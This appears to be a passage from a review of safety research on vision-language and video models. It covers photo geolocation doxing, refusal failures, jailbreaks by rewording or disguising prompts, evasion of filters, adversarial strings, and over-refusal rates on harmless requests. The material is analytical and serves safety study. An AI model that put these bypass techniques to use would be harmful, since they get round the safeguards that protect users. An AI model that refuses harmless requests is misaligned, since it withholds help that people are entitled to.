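Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, built a test closer to that risk. They took 500 photographs themselves in six parts of California, so they exposed no strangers. The set included staged selfies and pictures of private homes and reflections in car bodies. The models had to give an address, and an answer counted as precise if it was within 564 metres of the true location, the radius that California law uses to define precise location. For comparison, 268 people without special experience answered the same kind of question.

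| | Gave a usable location | Precise, out of all photographs | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.1% | 6.0% | 37.2 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| o3 | 80.8% | 14.7% | 5.5 km |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 13.8% | 6.1 km |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 7.5% | 30.9 km |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 6.0% | 0.4 km |
| Claude Opus 4, without reasoning | 24.0% | 5.3% | 30.0 km |
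| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 23.4% | 4.9% | 9.6 km |

The median errors cover only the photographs for which a model gave a usable location. With three guesses, GPT-5's share of precise answers rose to 22.0%.

Luo and colleagues conclude that most of the 13 models outperform non-experts. Eight models do so on precise answers, though GPT-4o's lead is only 0.02 points. On the researchers' combined score, which also counts how often a model answers and how far off it is, four models beat people with a single guess. The evidence is strong for the best models and mixed for the rest.

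Photographs of private homes were harder to locate than personal photographs taken elsewhere. The share of precise answers was 11.1 percentage points lower for homes, and another 2.8 points lower when the photograph showed both a person and a home. The overall averages therefore overstate the risk to someone who posts a selfie taken at home. They may understate the risk from a stalker who can compare several pictures. According to *GEO-Detective* (2025), earlier research found that several rounds of questions often reveal more than a single round. *Not Where You Think* (2026) notes that a reasoning model with web search can also draw on outside knowledge.

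A caption can reveal more about where a photograph was taken than the image does. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested models on Korean locations, and all of them did poorly with the image alone. When the caption contained explicit location clues, o3 and Gemini placed more than 45% of the pictures within a kilometre of the correct location. The weaker models gained the most from captions, so choosing a less capable model offers little protection to someone who names a local café in the caption.

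### When a location should stay private

A model should tell a tourist the name of a cathedral but not give a stranger the address of a house, so refusing every question about location would be a poor rule. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) therefore treats both disclosing too much and disclosing too little as errors, and adjusts the level of detail to the scene. Neither MMDT nor Luo and colleagues' test penalises a model for withholding a harmless location.

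Some common precautions don't address a model's ability to infer location. *GeoCloak* (2026) points out that deleting a photograph's GPS data leaves the buildings and signs that a model uses. It proposes editing the revealing detail instead. In one example, the edited photograph still looked natural, but a model placed it in Bucharest, 5,243 km from the right location. Blurring gave limited protection in Luo and colleagues' tests because other clues remained. Llama Guard 4, a safety filter from Meta, consistently labelled the inputs safe, presumably because neither a selfie nor the question "Where is it?" looks harmful.

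### Age and ethnicity

To test whether models disclose personal attributes, Xu and colleagues used 435 selfies and identity photographs of 29 people. GPT-4V named the labelled ethnicity in 82.76% of cases and came within five years of the person's age in 72.41%. The researchers probably tested it on only one photograph per person, because all of its scores correspond to whole numbers out of 29, which would be unlikely if they had used all 435 pictures. Its ethnicity score would then be 24 out of 29, and with so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 92%.

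The scores mix skill with willingness to answer, because a refusal counts as a failed guess. Gemini Pro 1.5 got only 10.59% of ethnicities right, but it refused 78.35% of the requests. It was right about half the time when it did answer. (The summary of results gives its refusal rate as 100%.)

Xu and colleagues also conclude that every model predicts ethnicity more accurately than age, but this is true only if the age has to be exact. When ages within five years count as correct, the larger of the two LLaVA versions in this test got 69% of ages right and 34% of ethnicities, partly because it refused almost half the questions about ethnicity.

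A wrong guess can also do harm. A landlord who asks a model about an applicant's ethnicity may discriminate based on the answer whether or not it is correct, and a test of accuracy doesn't measure this harm.

### Withholding what is written on the page

In the document test, the model needs no inference at all. The researchers gave models scanned letters, reports and medical records and told them to help the user, but never to reveal names, addresses, email addresses or phone numbers. The user then asked for exactly such a detail. The correct response was always to refuse:

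| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 13.75% |
| GPT-4V | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.75% |
| InternVL2-8B | 2.5% |
| Mini-InternVL | 0.6% |
| CogVLM | 0% |

The appendix gives the number of documents as 145 in one sentence and 160 in another. The percentages fit 160. Gemini, for example, refused 92 requests and tried to answer 68.

In these failures, the models usually followed the user's request over the earlier instruction, which listed the forbidden details and required refusal. A model could have passed by matching the question to that list, without knowing why a phone number is sensitive, so ignorance of privacy can't explain the failures. Training models to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's might fix this, though teaching them more about privacy law probably would not.

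The test counts attempts to answer, so a model that misread the document and gave a wrong name would fail without disclosing anything. Because the test includes no permitted questions, such as whether the page contains a table, it can't show whether Gemini followed the instruction better than the others or refused more of everything. Gemini also refused nearly half the fairness items. Even at Gemini's refusal rate, more than four in ten such requests would go unrefused at a hospital that relied on the instruction alone. Removing the private details before the model receives the document is safer.

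### What models refuse

Xu and colleagues also asked about personal details visible in ordinary photographs, such as credit cards, licence plates and medical scans. Combining that test with the others shows how little one kind of refusal predicts another:

| Model | ZIP code of a street | Detail in a photograph | Ethnicity from a selfie | Detail in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 1.6–3.6% | 90.0% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
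| GPT-4o | 0% | 16.7% | 100% | 10% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 2.1–2.3% | 62.4% | 78.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0% | 37.1% | 100% | 13.75% |
| CogVLM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4V refused most requests to read a card number or an address but readily guessed people's ethnicity, while GPT-4o did the opposite. This seems to result from separate rules for different kinds of request. Xu and colleagues likewise attribute the refusals about faces to strict guardrails for pictures of people. CogVLM's 100% refusal rate is odd because the model refused nothing else in the table, and it may reflect a fault in the test or in how the researchers recognised refusals.

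GPT-4o also refused an unrelated question more often than it refused requests for the private detail. When the researchers showed it the same photographs and asked about the shape of the moon, it refused 20.8% of the time. The photographs alone seem to have triggered some of the refusals.

Newer models show little sign of withholding locations more firmly. In Luo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave a usable location for 13% of the photographs and its successor GPT-5 for 78%. Not every missing answer was necessarily a refusal, since a model may also have been unsure or have ignored the required format. But when the researchers had GPT-4o reason about the visible clues first, it gave a location for 74% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered. The two Claude models, which had also answered rarely, gave locations for 85% and 94% of the photographs they had left unanswered. A firm rule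 against locating people's homes should have prevented these answers despite the change of wording.

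## Why the failures recur and what reduces them

Xu and colleagues suggest causes for each kind of failure in MMDT. They compared finished models without changing anything inside them, so most of their list is conjecture. To test a cause, an experimenter has to change it and leave everything else alone:

| Perspective | Suggested cause | An experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety training covers too few risky situations, and filters are weak | Add one category of request to the training and see whether refusals rise there |
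| Hallucination | Models make poor use of the picture, attend too much to the text or reason badly | Change one detail of the picture and keep the question |
| Fairness | The training data is biased, and models exaggerate the bias | Train the same model on balanced data |
| Privacy | Models memorise private training data | Remove a picture and train the model again |
| Adversarial robustness | Models train only on clean data | Add altered inputs to the training |
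| Unfamiliar inputs | The training data contains too few styles and subjects | Add paintings, then test on a style left out |

The suggested cause of privacy failures explains copying but not why a model can locate an ordinary street. Most of these experiments require training a model, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial one. The best causal evidence therefore comes from open models with about seven or eight billion parameters.

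### Why a picture can weaken refusals

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared requests that included a picture with versions that replaced the picture with a written caption. The two versions mean roughly the same thing, so any difference in how a model processes them comes mainly from the medium.

Zou and colleagues examined the activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer, in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. A simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests from these numbers about 90% of the time when the requests were written, but only about 65% of the time when they included pictures. When they trained the classifier on written requests and applied it to those with pictures, it labelled about 70% of the harmful ones safe.

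They then tested whether this shift causes the failures by removing it. Let $s$ be the average activation for harmless written requests minus the average for harmful ones. Moving along $s$ makes a request look safer to the model. For a given request, let $x$ be the activation with the picture and $m$ the change from the caption version to the picture version. The correction, called ShiftDC, removes only the part of $m$ that lies along $s$:

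$$\hat{x}=x-\frac{m\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

If the picture moves the activation 3 units along $s$ and 4 units at right angles to it, the correction removes the 3 and keeps the 4, which should preserve what the picture shows.

On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests in 13 categories, this lowered LLaVA's attack success rate for requests written in a picture from 69.3% to 39.7%. Zou and colleagues list eight of the categories separately. If the overall average gives every category equal weight, the results for the other five follow by subtraction:

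| Form of the request | Eight listed categories | Other five categories |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 22.5% | 92% |
| Written in a picture | 52.7% | 96% |
| Written in a picture, with the correction | 9.6% | 88% |

In the first eight categories, the picture made the model refuse less often, and the correction restored the refusals. In the other five, the model hardly ever refused even text-only requests, so the correction had little to restore. Zou and colleagues count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some answers in those five categories may have been harmless.

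The experiment is good evidence that the shift causes failures in these older models, but the shift doesn't explain everything. In three of the five models that Zou and colleagues tested, attacks with a generated picture of the forbidden subject succeeded less often than the same requests in text. If every picture made a request look safer, the attacks with pictures should have succeeded more often. A weak model may have failed to connect the picture with the question.

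Zou and colleagues cite several studies which found that language models forget little of their safety training while learning to handle pictures. This is evidence against the rival explanation that such forgetting causes the failures. They also cite an experiment in which replacing a picture's embeddings with the nearest word embeddings made unsafe answers much less common, which fits the idea that refusals depend on input that resembles words.

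Another possible cause is harmful material in the training data. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a safety filter to remove such material from LLaVA's data. The model's attack success rate was 65.7% with the filtered data and 64.3% with the original, so removing the material the filter found did not help.

### Refusals that depend on wording

Developers often repair a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. For safety, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues found that in VLGuard, a widely used dataset of this kind, one word opened more than 80% of the harmless questions, while another opened only harmful ones. A model trained on these examples could learn to refuse based on the opening word alone.

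They tested this by changing the opening word and keeping the meaning. Here are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The tester had three attempts at each reworded harmful request and one at everything else:

| Training | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, reworded | Harmless requests refused, original wording | Harmless requests refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
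| Fine-tuned on VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |

The extra attempts explain only part of the rise, since about a quarter of harmful requests succeeded after a single rewording. Paraphrases that kept the meaning but avoided the telling word rarely succeeded. Masking that word in a request also changed the probability of a refusal. Together, these results are strong evidence that the fine-tuned model relied on a surface cue.

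A developer who tested the model only on VLGuard's own wording would have concluded that fine-tuning had nearly eliminated the problem.

### Refusals that depend on the form of the answer

Many current models can answer with a location in the picture, such as a point or a box around an object. A robot or a browsing agent can act on that location directly. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differ only in whether the model should answer in text or give a location. All five models they tested refused location requests less often. These are the averages:

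| Type of harm | Refused in text | Refused as a location |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social stereotypes | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Dangerous instructions to a robot | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rates, but on the robot instructions its rate fell from 86.0% in text to 39.6% for locations.

Both versions use the same picture and question, so a failure to see the danger can't explain the gap. In one model, VisionReasoner-7B, the written reasoning supported refusal for 64.5% of the stereotype requests, yet the model gave a location for more than 99% of them. Barrios and Barrios found a similar gap between recognising a danger and mentioning it.

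Shayegani and colleagues suspected that models learn refusal as a kind of text answer and learn separately that a location request gets a location. They tested this by changing the safety examples used to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Safety examples in training | Direct harm refused in text | Direct harm refused as a location |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0% | 9.7% |
| Text questions only | 86.5% | 1.8% |
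| Location requests only | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Both | 92.9% | 96.5% |

Training on location refusals carried over to text questions, but training on text refusals alone didn't carry over to location requests. The comparison isn't quite even, because text questions supplied only about one in six of the refusals in the full mixture, so the text-only version had far fewer examples. Having fewer examples doesn't explain why it refused location requests less often than the original model. Its training also included ordinary location requests, which may have strengthened its tendency to always give a location.

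The researchers changed only the language model, not the image encoder or projector, so in this case the language model was already receiving enough information to refuse.

### Risks missing from safety training

Xu and colleagues suggest that image generators do badly on gambling and intellectual property because developers neglected those categories or because the categories are complex. They did not test either explanation.

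Shayegani and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained their models on direct harm and social stereotypes, then tested them on robot instructions, a subject absent from the training. Location refusals by Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. The trained model refused 97.2% of requests that would harm a person, but only 59.0% of those that would harm the robot and 64.0% of those that would damage property. Refusal therefore generalized best to the kind of victim that was probably most common in the training examples. But the test set has only 164 items, and its three groups may differ in difficulty.

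### Counting, position and expectation

The evidence that models make errors based on learned associations is stronger than the evidence for why they make them. CounterCount changed only the number of parts in a picture and found that most of the resulting errors matched the usual number. This shows that expectations override the picture, but not whether the cause is the training captions, the image encoder or the way the language model combines the picture with its prior knowledge.

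Xu and colleagues suggest that the failures come from weak use of the picture, poor reasoning and an imbalance of attention between words and image patches. These explanations are plausible, but MMDT can't distinguish them because any of them could produce the same wrong count. For image generators, the rewriting experiment in GenOlympiad separates planning a picture from producing it, and the main spatial weakness seems to come from producing it.

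### Failures that reappear in video

Potter and colleagues used VMDT to test seven models that generate video from text and 19 that answer questions about video. VMDT covers all of MMDT's perspectives except robustness to unfamiliar inputs.

Video generators also do poorly at counting and position, averaging below 50% on both tasks, and have difficulty generating readable text. Models that answer questions about video did worst on position and on understanding a scene over time, where they averaged about 35%. They also accepted false premises, averaging only 32.7% accuracy on misleading questions.

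The four open video generators refused nothing. These are the shares of harmful prompts that the models accepted and the shares that ended in a harmful video:

| Model | Plain, accepted | Plain, harmful | Disguised, accepted | Disguised, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models | 100% | 34–46% | 100% | 14–26% |
| Luma | 58% | 19% | 92% | 14% |
| Pika | 95% | 52% | 100% | 28% |
| Amazon Nova Reel | 19% | 8% | 54% | 11% |

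Pika, a commercial service, had the highest harmful generation rate of the seven models, so closed models aren't necessarily safe. Potter and colleagues write that disguised prompts consistently led to fewer harmful videos, but Nova Reel is an exception, as Nova Canvas was for images. Both Amazon models depend on a filter that disguised prompts often get past.

Some risks exist only in video. A sequence can be harmful even if each frame is harmless on its own, and rapid flashing can trigger a seizure in people with photosensitive epilepsy. A judge that gets ten frames from a clip, as VMDT's does, could easily miss the flashing. VMDT's judge agreed with human annotators 86% of the time overall, but a figure for flashing alone would be more useful.

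Signs of memorisation reappear as well. VideoCrafter2 sometimes reproduced watermarks from its training videos, as six image generators did in MMDT.

### What a larger model fixes

VMDT includes several sizes of the same model, which makes it possible to ask whether failures disappear as models grow. For the models that answer questions about video, the answer depends on the perspective:

| What Potter and colleagues measured | Larger models compared with smaller ones |
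|---|---|
| Hallucination | Better within each family, with one exception |
| Resistance to altered videos | Generally better within families |
| Safety | No correlation |
| Gender and age stereotypes | Generally worse |
| Historical accuracy | Better |
| Inferring a location | More accurate, so the privacy risk is greater |

Across the 19 models, the correlation between model size and location accuracy is 0.544, so size accounts for about 30% of the variation in accuracy (0.544² ≈ 0.30). Models in the same family share data and training methods, so these 19 provide less independent evidence than 19 unrelated models would.

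The safety result is the most useful one for choosing a fix. If size doesn't predict safety, making models larger won't make them safer, and the gap between open and closed models presumably comes from what their developers did in training or added afterwards.

Larger models also make mistakes in counting and position. InternVL2.5-78B, an open model, hallucinated least of the 19 models tested, but the best models still scored only about 65% overall. Larger models tend to do better, but there are exceptions. In MMDT, Amazon's smaller Nova Lite did slightly better than Nova Pro on altered images.

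### Fine-tuning and unlearning

Safety fine-tuning usually balances two goals. Let $D_u$ be the unsafe examples and $D_r$ the ordinary ones that the model should still handle well. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\ell_u(\theta;D_u)+\gamma\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r)$$

The first term is high when the model responds badly to unsafe requests, and the second is high when it responds badly to ordinary ones. A larger $\gamma$ helps preserve the model's performance on ordinary requests but makes it somewhat less safe.

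This training can work very well on the kinds of requests it covers. In Shayegani and colleagues' experiment, location refusals for direct harm rose from 9.7% to 96.5%, while accuracy on ordinary pointing tasks barely changed (65.5% to 65.4%). The gain on robot instructions shows that the model learned more than the two subjects it was trained on. The training works much less well against attacks adapted to its data, such as the rewording in *Safety Mirage*. More varied training questions should reduce that weakness, because no single word would then predict the answer.

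Chen and colleagues' own solution is unlearning, which trains a model to lose a capability without teaching it a particular refusal. One version pushes the activations $M_\theta(x)$ for an unsafe input $x$ towards a random vector $v$, multiplied by a constant $c$:

$$\ell_u=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_u}\,\|M_\theta(x)-c\,v\|^2$$

The model then has little usable information about the request. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate of harmful answers fell to 1.3% for requests in their original wording and 10.2% for reworded requests, compared with 55.0% for reworded requests after ordinary fine-tuning. Refusals of reworded harmless requests fell from 91.8% to 7.6%. Accuracy on a standard set of picture questions fell by 1.5 points.

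But the unlearned model refused fewer than 5% of the unsafe requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94%. An irrelevant answer keeps harmful information from an attacker, but a user in danger needs a warning or a referral and gets neither. A tester who measured only refusals would also wrongly conclude that the model was unsafe.

The evidence doesn't establish that unlearning resists a determined attacker. The rewording exploits a weakness of fine-tuning on VLGuard's refusals, so a method that doesn't use those refusals was likely to do better. Chen and colleagues also tried a string of text optimised to produce harmful answers. It succeeded 2.3% of the time against the unlearned model and 5.5% against the fine-tuned one. But they had optimised the string on the original LLaVA, so these rates measure how well the attack transfers to the other two models. An attacker with the unlearned model's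 parameters could optimise a string against it directly.

### Filters on the request and the response

Developers can update a filter on requests or answers without retraining the model, and can use it with a model that never refuses requests itself. The clearest gain reported so far is against prompt injection, where Anthropic's improved safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 in the browser from 8.0% to 1.4%.

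Attackers mainly adapt to filters by disguising their prompts, which works on the simpler filters. Nova Reel accepted nearly three times as many disguised prompts as plain ones. Filters on the model's output are harder to avoid because the attacker wants recognisable harmful content. Neither prompt filters nor output filters help much when the harm depends on context, as when a user sends a rooftop photograph with a cheerful question.

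Stacking filters catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless requests. If $k$ filters each wrongly block a share $f$ of harmless requests, and their errors are unrelated, the total share blocked is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

Three filters that each wrongly block 5% would together block about 14%.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. At each step, a program looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most damage, and the developer then adjusts the model to answer correctly anyway:

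$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct answer, $f_\theta$ the model, $L$ its error and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed. The method requires a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack. It also protects mainly against the kind of change the developer chose for training. For example, a model trained to ignore faint patterns may still treat a clearly legible forged system alert as real.

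Xu and colleagues attribute failures on altered inputs to a lack of adversarial training, but MMDT and VMDT compare finished models and don't measure how much that training would help. Ordinary safety fine-tuning provides some protection, since the optimised string in *Safety Mirage* succeeded 72.9% of the time against the original LLaVA and 5.5% against the fine-tuned one. That protection seems to disappear when the attacker has the model's parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues' images jailbroke every model they were optimised against, including those with safety-trained language models.

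OpenRT's results suggest that training on known jailbreaks has a similar weakness against newer ones.

### Making better use of the picture

To reduce hallucination, Xu and colleagues recommend checking answers with external tools, rebalancing attention between words and image patches, and training models to prefer answers that match the picture. For instance, an object detector could confirm that a bicycle is in the picture before the model describes its colour. They do not report how much any of these methods helps. In CounterCount, blurring everything but the parts to count improved results by only about four points, which suggests that directing a model to the right place solves only a little of the problem.

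One safety method, ECSO, turns the picture into a caption so that the language model can apply the refusals it learned for text. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, ECSO lowered LLaVA's attack success rate for requests written in a picture from 69.3% to 43.0%. It also lowered the model's score on a test of general visual ability from 30.5 to 25.4, probably because captions leave out details such as texture and arrangement. ShiftDC did slightly better on safety and left the visual score at 30.4. The comparison used attacks that were already public, and nobody had adapted them to either method.

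A model that relies more on the picture than on learned expectations will correctly count three legs on a three-legged dog, but it may also be easier to mislead with a doctored picture.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures over-refusal with 300 harmless requests that look dangerous. In one group, something only seems threatening, such as a model dinosaur in a zoo exhibit. In another, the picture shows harm in order to oppose it, such as a poster against domestic violence. Requests in the third group can be misread in an absurd way. For example, a user shares a photograph of a girl holding a parrot and asks whether it is safe to put "it" in a cage, where "it" could be misread as the girl.

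Human judges counted the refusals. These are some of the results from 2024:

| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, website | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, developer interface | 65.3% |
| Gemini Advanced, website | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, developer interface | 34.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus, developer interface | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o, developer interface | 8.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.7% |
| GPT-4V, developer interface | 2.0% |

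(Li and colleagues give Gemini Advanced's average as 63.67%, but its three group scores average 62.67%.)

The difference between the two versions of Claude 3 Opus shows how much the surrounding service can matter. Li and colleagues suspect that stricter policies and extra filters on the website caused it, but they couldn't confirm this. Some refusals may have been justified, since most annotators thought that 9% of the items could not be answered without harmful content.

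Li and colleagues also made harmful versions of their items and found that models that refused more of these tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. This trade-off may not be inevitable, because GPT-4V refused 2% of Li and colleagues' harmless items but rejected 96.5% of the harmful inputs in MMDT. General reluctance therefore doesn't explain its safety score, although the two tests may have used different versions of the model.

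To find the source of mistaken refusals, Li and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro a correct caption and then an explanation of what the user wanted. For images of things that only seem threatening, the caption often stopped the refusal, so the model had misperceived the picture. For the other two groups, the models usually still refused after receiving both. With only ten items in each group, this only suggests that those errors come from the decision to refuse.

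Newer results show how much the training mixture matters. Shayegani and colleagues also cite results from Rong and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B. These are the refusal rates on MOSSBench before and after different kinds of training:

| Model and training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, full mixture | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mixture without text-question safety data | 15.3% | 55.0% |
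| VisionReasoner-7B, full mixture | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, Think in Safety | 21.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, VLGuard | 21.0% | 95.0% |

The full mixture includes harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones and uses the original model's correct answers as targets. This seems to limit over-refusal but doesn't prevent it. The VLGuard result fits what Chen and colleagues found about that dataset's wording, though Rong and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the opening words caused it.

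Whether the extra refusals of harmless requests are acceptable depends on what users ask. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. If Qwen3-VL-8B's results hold there, training with the full mixture stops about 15 more harmful text requests. If 1% of the harmless requests resemble MOSSBench's, the model also refuses about 9 more of those, and if 10% do, about 93 more.

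Instructions can cause the same problem without any training. A safety instruction that also gave Qwen3-VL-8B a way to refuse in coordinates raised its refusal rate on one set of harmless text questions from 0% to 43.7%. Zou and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that a defensive prompt shifted the activations for both harmful and harmless requests towards the harmful side. ShiftDC raised false alarms by at most 1.6 points, but Zou and colleagues measured this on ordinary questions, which are easier to recognise as harmless than MOSSBench's.

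### When one gain causes another loss

Refusals can improve a model's safety score but distort its scores on other tests. Llama 3.2, for example, appeared fair on stereotypes largely because it refused to answer. A developer who adds safety training should therefore repeat the fairness and hallucination tests.

Potter and colleagues report a trade-off between bias and historical accuracy. Video generators were more biased towards men and white people than image generators but drew fewer historically inaccurate groups. Larger question-answering models had stronger stereotypes but made fewer historical errors. The video result could arise without any trade-off in training, because a generator that mostly draws white men will get the Founding Fathers right by default. Smaller question-answering models may have guessed more often, which would make them appear less stereotyped but cause more historical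 errors.

Google's experience with Gemini in 2024 is better evidence of a real trade-off, because the company says that tuning the model to show a range of people caused the historical errors. It also suggests that training on both prompts that specify a group and prompts that don't could reduce such errors.

VMDT also gives some support to the worry that generators become more dangerous as they follow prompts more accurately, though the evidence comes from only five models, too few to establish a rule. Among the five video generators that accepted at least 97% of harmful prompts overall, VideoCrafter2 had the lowest accuracy on the hallucination test and produced the fewest harmful videos, while Pika had the highest accuracy and produced the most.

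Privacy also conflicts with perception. A model that reads distant street signs correctly makes fewer mistakes about a picture but can also more easily work out where someone lives. Making it worse at reading signs would be a poor solution, so developers have to train it separately to recognise when to withhold a location.
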